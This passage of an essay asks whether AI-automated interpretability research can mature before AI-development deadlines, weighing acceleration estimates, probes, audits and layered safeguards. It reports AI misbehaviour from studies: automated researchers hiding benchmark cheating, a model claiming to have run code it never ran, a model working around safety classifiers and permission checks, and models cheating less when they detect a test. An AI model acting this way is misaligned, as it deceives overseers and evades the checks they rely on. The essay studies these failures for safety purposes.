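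None of these studies shows an agent inventing a concept that interpretability lacked. The belief study does show an agent using a borrowed concept, which may be valuable because borrowing saves the time needed to come up with a new idea. A system that routinely searches 43 million papers from other fields might have found the idea behind sparse autoencoders sooner than interpretability researchers did. This would be hard to test retrospectively, because today's models have already been trained on text about sparse autoencoders.

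Borrowing from other fields can't help if none of them has the missing concept yet, and a good definition of a feature may be such a concept. An agent could run thousands of experiments on features without noticing that the definition was the problem, much as people did with the car circuit in InceptionV1.

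## Would automation help interpretability more than it helps AI development?

The AI systems that might speed up interpretability are already speeding up the development of new AI. If both fields go twice as fast, interpretability takes half as long to mature, but the deadline also arrives in half the time, so interpretability is no more likely to mature in time.

Let W be the years of interpretability work left and D the years until the deadline, both at today's pace. If AI makes interpretability *a* times faster and AI development *b* times faster, interpretability is ready in time only if

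W / a ≤ D / b, which is the same as a / b ≥ W / D

In the invented science of ten discoveries, about 31 years of work remained even when each experiment took one day. To finish before a deadline four years away, interpretability has to speed up at least 31/4 times as much as AI development does, or nearly 8 times as much. If AI development doubles its pace, the deadline is only two years away, and interpretability has to go more than 15 times as fast. Faster experiments would hardly help, so each new idea would have to arrive in about four months instead of three years, or in under two months with the two-year deadline.

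### How much faster AI development has become

The best measurement so far comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and they tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

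Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. For the ten-discovery example, that range makes a large difference:

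| Speed-up in AI development | When a deadline four years away arrives | Speed-up interpretability needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (METR's lowest figure) | 3.6 years | 8.5 times |
| 1.4 times (other companies included) | 2.9 years | 11 times |
| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 2 years | 15.5 times |
| 2.9 times (METR's highest figure) | 1.4 years | 22 times |

If a four-year forecast already allows for AI speeding up AI development, the original figure of nearly 8 applies, because using the table would count that speed-up twice.

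According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

Anthropic also reports that Claude led over a quarter of the company's AI research and development by August 2026. That figure uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic says Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously, and that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time.

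Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how the company divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research. KSL reports that the share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. The higher share is mildly encouraging, and these figures are the closest thing to a published comparison of how much automation helps safety research and AI development. But they measure computing power rather than research results, and they cover only one week at one company. They are also a poor guide to interpretability, which often needs much less computing power than other AI research.

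### From faster researchers to faster progress

A doubling of progress implies that researchers themselves have sped up by much more than two times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, tries to estimate how much. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the calculation starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one source of progress, because companies also train models with more computing power. For overall progress to double, Cotra estimates, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

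pace of discovery = constant × √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed of progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, about 12 times. Such reports may be too high. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

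Cotra's tenfold speed-up is meant to work as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside, so it covers thinking as well as typing. If interpretability researchers got the same speed-up and never had to wait for computing power, they would finish the ten discoveries in about three years. That would meet a deadline four years away, but not if faster AI development brought the deadline forward to two years. Interpretability would speed up tenfold and AI development twofold, a ratio of 5, but meeting the deadline would require a ratio of nearly 8.

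This is the best case for interpretability, and it depends on AI helping its researchers as much as it helps people who improve algorithms. It may not, because someone improving an algorithm can usually measure whether the new version scores higher, while someone explaining a circuit has no such score. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that AI progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to verify than on programming and mathematics.

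Nobody seems to have measured how much automation speeds up interpretability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says existing data may not show whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety, and proposes that companies track this.

Companies can also change the ratio directly. Suppose Anthropic raised safety's share of research computing from 6% to 24%. By Cotra's formula, four times the computing power would double the pace of safety research. AI development would lose about a fifth of its computing power but slow by only about a tenth. Interpretability would gain less than other safety research if it is limited by ideas rather than computing power.

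### Research that a computer can grade

Interpretability would benefit more from AI if it had a score of its own. A proposal posted on an online forum in 2025 argues that it could. The argument relies on *automatic verification*, which means checking a research result by a fixed procedure, without expert judgement. Nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether an explanation of a network is correct. But a program could check whether the explanation is useful for predicting what the network does, and the proposal would use that as the score:

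1. A research agent studies a target model, practises on some sample tasks, and develops a method of interpreting the model.
2. The agent applies the method once and stores the result. The cost of this step doesn't count against it.
3. A second agent attempts tasks that the first has never seen, once with the stored interpretation and once without.
4. The method's score depends on how much more accurate the second agent's answers are with the interpretation, and how much computing it saves.

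The tasks should have answers that are hard to predict by experimenting with prompts but easy to check. One example is predicting how well a model would perform with the best possible prompt. Another is predicting whether a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, will also work on new requests. If the second agent needs 1,000 trial runs to predict this without the interpretation and 50 with it, the interpretation evidently contains something true about the model. The proposal suggests about 25 tasks would be enough.

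Because the score doesn't specify what an interpretation should look like, researchers would not have to define a feature first. Agents could try thousands of ways of dividing up a network and keep whichever predicted best. If that worked, computing time would replace some of the time the field spends finding ideas, as the ten-discovery example requires. The proposal forecast, with 66% confidence, that AI would become capable of open-ended interpretability research, including new paradigms, between 2027 and 2030. It made no such forecast about other kinds of alignment research, such as working out what it would mean for an AI to accept correction, because nobody can write down a score for those in advance.

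Karvonen and colleagues have already run a small test of much the same approach. In their experiment on predicting the effects of changed prompts, described earlier, none of the three interpretability tools they tried improved the predictions. This shows that researchers can use such a score to reject tools that don't help, but not that agents could find one that does.

The proposal also acknowledges several limits. It gives a 15% chance that purely behavioural methods would beat interpretability on every task. A more serious limit is that it can't score the tasks people most want to use interpretability for. For example, an agent looking for situations in which a model would behave dangerously needs something that recognises dangerous behaviour, probably another AI model acting as a judge. Agents that optimise hard against a judge learn its biases instead of the truth. The hope is therefore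 that a method that works on the scored tasks will also work on questions where nobody could check the answer, such as whether a model is deceiving its developers.

### Two tests from August 2026

Two studies, both with researchers from Anthropic, suggest how much difference a score makes to automated research. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. All ten already had public benchmarks.

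For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. On each benchmark the score was

(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

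so a model that went from 60% honest answers to 80% would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. If a method leaves any one benchmark where it was, that mean is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easiest part of the problem.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

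Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But the agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests they didn't need people to give them a starting point. Their success didn't depend on exploring widely either, since the variety of their ideas fell slightly while their scores rose. This looks more like efficient search than a series of new concepts.

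In the second study, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge research that has no score. Given two proposals for AI safety research, a model had to say which one experienced researchers preferred. To get reliable answers, Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the 92 pairs with judgements they held with strong confidence. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with these answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Guessing would do that well on 92 pairs about once in 25 tries, so Fable 5 probably has some judgement of this kind, but not much.

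One commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, since people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. Agreeing with experts is also not the same as being right. Still, other tests of research judgement point the same way:

- *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas. They often picked the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans.
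- Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had agents propose 415 small experiments and rank them, then ran even the lowest-ranked ones. AI reviewers judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. But Kanke could not show that an agent's first choice was any better than whichever experiment it had written down first.
- *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models are persistently too optimistic about whether a proposed study would work.

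If an agent can run all 415 experiments and a program can pick out the good results, it hardly matters that the agent ranked the experiments badly. Interpretability researchers can also run many experiments, but they have no such program, so someone with good judgement still has to decide which results mean anything. AI developers can use benchmarks for much of this, so for now automation probably helps AI development more. A good automatic score for interpretability could reverse this, and building one may be more useful than developing another method of finding features.

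### Can people trust an AI's explanation of an AI?

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says AI labour may be the only way to do enough alignment research in time. If AI systems do the research that improves AI while safety work is left to humans, who are slow and scarce, he expects the humans to run out of time. He therefore wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks these should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and that they could then help build one.

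He sees two main ways this could go wrong. The AI might be scheming, and sabotage its research or hold back its best work. Or the AI might be honest, but people might fail to tell good research from bad. He thinks the severity of the second problem depends on the type of research. The easiest to judge is work that aims to raise a number, such as a score on Chen and colleagues' benchmarks. Research that resembles ordinary science is harder, though people have a good record of evaluating it. The hardest is conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it.

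Interpretability includes all three kinds of work. Reducing a sparse autoencoder's error means lowering a measurable number, and testing what a circuit does is ordinary science. Deciding what a feature is, or what would count as explaining a whole model, is conceptual. AI's conceptual work is the hardest to check, and concepts are what the field lacks according to the sequence version of the timescale argument.

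*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the second problem could be fatal on its own. Even without sabotage, automated researchers could produce a convincing safety case containing a systematic mistake that neither people nor other AIs notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. This is arguably worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can stop.

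Automating interpretability also risks becoming circular. People want to look inside AI systems because they can't trust behaviour alone. If an AI does the looking, they have to trust that AI, and the usual way to check whether they should is to look inside it. In a small example from Chen and colleagues' study, the monitor that checked the automated researchers' code for cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers. The team detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide that a method had used benchmark data, but nobody knows how many cases the monitoring missed.

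There are at least three replies, and the first two are good ones.

Researchers can check an explanation without trusting whoever produced it. If an AI reports that a certain group of neurons makes a model lie about its test results, researchers can switch those neurons off and see whether the lying stops. A dishonest AI can't make a false claim pass that test any more than a dishonest mathematician can make a false proof pass a proof checker. But the AI could give true explanations of everything harmless and leave out the part that matters. Researchers could require explanations to account for nearly all of a model's behaviour, but the unexplained remainder could still be large. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to KSL, so explaining 99.9% of them would leave about a million unexplained.

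The second reply is that people could start with a model that is too weak to scheme successfully, or one they can control by ordinary means, and use it to develop tools for inspecting the next model. The 2025 proposal similarly argues that automated interpretability is most valuable if it arrives while control based on behaviour still works. This approach avoids the circularity as long as each model is good enough to inspect its successor and no large error is passed on. Anthropic has described how the second condition could fail. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, it warned that when AI builds AI, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood".

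Carlsmith gives the third reply, which is that automated researchers could first do a huge amount of the checkable work, much of it on better ways to evaluate the rest. For instance, they could plant known faults in thousands of models and measure which kinds of oversight catch them. He also notes that difficulties in evaluating research slow down AI development too, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them. I expect this to help less than the other two, since AI development seems able to get a long way on benchmarks alone, and he accepts that the solutions might come too late. He also lists more ordinary ways to fail, such as having too few examples of good alignment research to learn from, or giving the work too little money and computing power.

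### Do people have to understand the result?

Checking takes human time, and that limits how much AI can speed anything up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company called it an example of Amdahl's law, which can be written as

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the share of the original work that people still do at their old speed, and s is how much faster AI makes the rest. If people keep a fifth of the work (h = 0.2) and AI does the rest ten times as fast (s = 10), the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. To reach the speed-up of nearly 8 in the ten-discovery example, people could keep at most 13% of the work, even if AI did everything else instantly. If AI development has doubled its pace, they could keep about 6%.

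It would save a lot of time if nobody had to understand the explanations. In mathematics, similarly, a computer can check an AI system's proof line by line, so people can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Some mathematicians would be satisfied with that, while others think the real goal is understanding and a proof is only a proxy for it.

Safety researchers have more reason than mathematicians to settle for the proxy. If a verified tool could reliably detect when a model was lying, a company could use it to decide whether to release the model, even if nobody understood how the tool worked. But a proof checker works because mathematicians have stated precisely what they want to prove, and no one has stated precisely what "this model will not deceive us" means. People would have to understand that claim well enough to know what the tool had tested and what it might have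 missed, even if they never understood why it was true.

People would also need some understanding to handle situations the tests did not cover. A tool that has worked only on today's models might fail on a new design, and someone who doesn't know why it works has no way to predict that. The AI that built the tool might be able to predict it, but then people would be relying on its word again.

The 2025 proposal treats human understanding as a useful extra that comes later. It suggests researchers could learn from whatever structures the agents discover, but says this might take more than a year. If the deadline is two years away, researchers would have time to do this about once.

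## Could partial understanding be enough in time?

Doctors have often used treatments that nobody could explain. Biologists may have needed a century to work out how living things function, but people benefited from medicine long before then. One possible reply to the timescale argument is therefore that we should ask how soon partial understanding of neural networks will become useful, and for which jobs, rather than how long full understanding will take.

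### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

In May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, scratched matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. He later exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Biologists discovered antibodies and viruses only in the 1890s, and identified the main kinds of cells behind lasting immunity only in the 1960s. By then vaccination had rid Europe and North America of smallpox. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

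Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, 72 years before John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain, fever and inflammation. The gap is longer for general anaesthesia. William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846. Biologists now know that many anaesthetics strengthen a chemical signal that quietens neurons, but 180 years on they still can't fully explain how a patient loses consciousness.

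Doctors could use these treatments safely because they could count what happened to many patients. If a treatment harms a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 3,000 patients in a row come to no harm, doctors can infer that the true rate of harm is probably below one in 1,000, even if they don't know how the treatment works.

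Patients also had good reason to accept some failures. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it, so a vaccine that very occasionally killed someone was still worth having. Anaesthesia was dangerous too. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952 and attributed one death in every 1,560 operations at least partly to it. The figure in rich countries is now about one in 100,000. Most of the improvement came from better drugs, training and monitoring of patients' oxygen and breathing, which doctors developed without needing a theory of consciousness.

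This approach has sometimes failed badly. Doctors gave aspirin to children for about 80 years before studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the brain and liver. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, although nobody had properly tested whether it was safe for unborn babies. It harmed more than 10,000 of them before the company withdrew it in 1961.

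### Four uses, from the shallowest to the deepest

Safety researchers want interpretability for several jobs, which need very different amounts of understanding:

| Use | What researchers have to establish | Available at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one incident | Why a model did one particular thing | Yes, if other evidence confirms the explanation |
| Watching for known warning signs | That some internal activity usually goes with a known kind of misbehaviour | Yes for signs with good examples, much less so for deception |
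| Auditing a model before release | Whether the model has serious problems that nobody has listed | Partly |
| Guaranteeing that no hidden aim exists | That nothing anywhere in the model amounts to such an aim | No |

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes explaining a single incident as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Investigators already know what happened, so they only need evidence for or against a few explanations.

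For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions from their natural language autoencoder and found that the model persistently represented the user's first language as something other than English. The model still answered one prompt in Russian after they changed the word "vodka" to "champagne". In the five conversations they studied, each with a different language, the model represented that language well before writing any of it. These findings led them to training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

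That case was easy in one respect, because the researchers could confirm the explanation by finding the faulty data. The DeepMind team considers a harder case, in which a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code. A company would respond very differently to a scheming model than to a confused one, and there might be no faulty file to show which it was.

**Watching for known warning signs.** The simplest tool for this is a *probe*, a small classifier that computes

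score = w · h + b

Here h is the model's internal activity, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A score above some threshold raises an alarm. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced h. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

Anthropic has similarly used sparse autoencoder features to watch for deception, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score). *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says Anthropic's tools regularly detected internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed none. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a similar finding for Mythos 5, which seemed to represent its reckless actions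 as transgressive while taking them.

When sabotage is rare, most alarms can be false, as in medical screening for rare diseases. Suppose one action in 100,000 is sabotage, and a probe catches 90% of sabotage but also flags 1% of innocent actions. In ten million actions, it would catch 90 of the 100 cases and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The DeepMind team therefore suggests using probes as a first layer, with slower and more expensive checks on whatever they flag. The team also reports significant conceptual problems with simple attempts to build a probe for deception. Researchers need clear examples of deception to train one, but they often struggle to tell whether a model was deceiving someone or was just mistaken.

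**Auditing a model before release.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes an audit. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder and looked for places where the model's internal activity didn't match its words. In one case, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs", but it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's description of the model's activity at those words included "never actually ran it in the session".

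Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found pointed to significant misalignment. But the investigator worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the audit provided little evidence about a model whose behaviour seemed fine. All the internal activity studied also came from an early version of the model. In an earlier audit, several teams tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before Anthropic's staff could use it as an agent. They found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed its most worrying behaviours.

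Tests with planted faults give a rough idea of how much an audit misses. In the test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents, one hidden motive lay behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the autoencoder, but without the training data, identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. If 20 auditors each had a 13% chance and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

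1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 94%

But researchers would then have to pick the right answer out of 20. They could check which proposed motive best predicts new behaviour, though this would be much harder if the model rarely acted on its motive.

The tool also needs work. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the tool's training doesn't penalise false additions to a description if the second model can still rebuild the activity from it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found ways to reduce false claims, but also that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. No one can measure the tool's accuracy where it matters most because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes, researchers know the truth about a hidden objective only if they planted it.

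Nobody has been able to guarantee that a large language model has no hidden aim. The nearest thing in practice is a company's overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's became slightly less confident in 2026, when the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5.1 as "low rather than very low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also accepts that "a sufficiently clever model" might fool its assessment.

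In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why a guarantee is so difficult. Researchers can find evidence of a deception circuit, but if they find none, they may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another replied that no existing explanation covers more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model that it tries to explain.

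*The limited upside of interpretability* goes further and argues that running a very complex system may be the fastest way to find out what it will do, however well people know its parts. A commenter replied with a good defence of partial understanding. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. In the same way, researchers might find a computation that checks whether a model is still in its test environment, change the result, and see the model start to misbehave. That would be a very good reason not to release the model, although failing to find such a computation would be only a weak reason to trust it.

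### A disease does not try to look healthy

The comparison with medicine has a serious weakness, because AI models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Smallpox did not change its behaviour when doctors observed it, so Jenner's successors could trust their counts. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results from its most extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

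Models can also recognise a test without saying so. Using an autoencoder, Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. By November 2026 the company's tools were linking test awareness to a definite choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

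An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line at the start said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that tests may understate how often a model cheats if the model can tell it is being tested.

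Bacteria can do something similar without intent. Antibiotics kill the vulnerable ones and leave the resistant ones to multiply. If developers keep retraining a model until their monitor stops raising alarms, they may get a model that behaves well, or one that misbehaves in ways the monitor can't detect. The DeepMind team has this worry about monitoring models' written reasoning, which it finds surprisingly useful but easy to break by accident.

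Trials also depend on failures that repeat. A model that passes 4,000 tests without a fault could still have a failure rate as high as about 3 in 4,000, or 750 in a million uses. A model might exploit this by misbehaving too rarely for a test of ordinary size to catch. To check whether its models could do this, Anthropic asks them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Without a source of randomness or a procedure in the prompt, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 attempts, so for now it seems unable to do this without help. But a model wouldn't need randomness if it were waiting for one good opportunity to misbehave.

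Finally, one missed deception might do far more harm than one bad reaction to a drug. When a patient died under chloroform, doctors could learn from the death before the next operation. Developers might not get the chance to learn from a model that had deceived them if nobody could stop it. Amodei notes that even when the stakes are much smaller, people keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because a few mistakes could do so much harm.

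But the objection doesn't apply to much of the misbehaviour that companies currently find, which is frequent enough to study and mild enough to survive. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored inside the company, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or launched other agents with those checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task. Developers can count problems like these, change something and count again, much as doctors do with side effects.

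### One safeguard among several

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make very reliable safeguards, since a clever AI could fake its behaviour more easily than its thoughts. He now expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to give high reliability against superintelligence without a breakthrough. He suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

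He would therefore combine many imperfect methods. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* lists several that need little or no interpretability. Developers can have another model read an AI's written reasoning, or edit that reasoning so that the AI concludes it isn't being tested. They can also ask many copies of the AI the same question, without any way for the copies to coordinate their answers, and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability is worth adding because it may fail in different cases from the other methods.

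A simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose two behavioural tests each miss 30% of deceptive models, and they miss the same ones, because those models recognise tests. Using both tests still misses 30%. Now add a check on internal activity that is much worse by itself and misses 70%, but whose misses have nothing to do with whether the model recognises tests. Together the three miss

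0.3 × 0.7 = 21%

A third behavioural test with the same blind spot would have added nothing, even if it missed only 30%. Reaching Nanda's 99.9% with such internal checks would take 16 of them, all independent of one another, and researchers have far fewer independent ways to look inside a model. A model that was good at hiding from one check would probably be good at hiding from others.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much to expect from the other methods. One, who works on AI control (ways of using a model safely even if it is misaligned), thinks developers may lose access to readable reasoning in the models they most need to control, and puts more weight on limiting what a model can do. Another argued in interpretability's favour that companies work hard to make their models sound friendly, so what a commercial model says about itself may be less trustworthy than what the same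 question reveals in a small research model. The commercial model's internal activity has been less shaped by that training and might be a better guide.

Nanda also hedges his pessimism. He doesn't think he can predict what "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" would discover, and he thinks it reasonably likely that AI systems will do research on that scale before superintelligence arrives.

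### Which uses would come too late?

Biology's slow progress is a weak reason to doubt that researchers will be able to explain incidents or watch for known warning signs in time. They already do both, years before most people's deadlines. These tools could stop working if models learn to hide from them or developers change how models are built, but we can't infer much from biology's timeline about whether researchers can keep them working. The tools would be most useful around the research deadline.

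The argument has moderate force against auditing. Audits find some real problems now, and one tool raises the success rate on one kind of planted fault from under 3% to 12 or 15%, which is a big improvement. But companies would want to catch far more than that before the handover deadline. Auditors may not need a full theory of neural networks to do that, but they do need tests on many kinds of hidden fault, including faults in models that know how auditors work. Nobody can say how long that will take.

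If the goal is a guarantee, the argument holds and may even be too optimistic. After more than a century of research, biologists still can't guarantee that a drug is safe by studying its mechanism, so regulators ask for trials. We therefore can't use the history of biology to estimate when interpretability could guarantee that a model has no hidden aim. A company that waits for such a guarantee before handing over control should expect to wait past any of the deadlines people now discuss, and one that hands over control sooner will be relying on its other safeguards.
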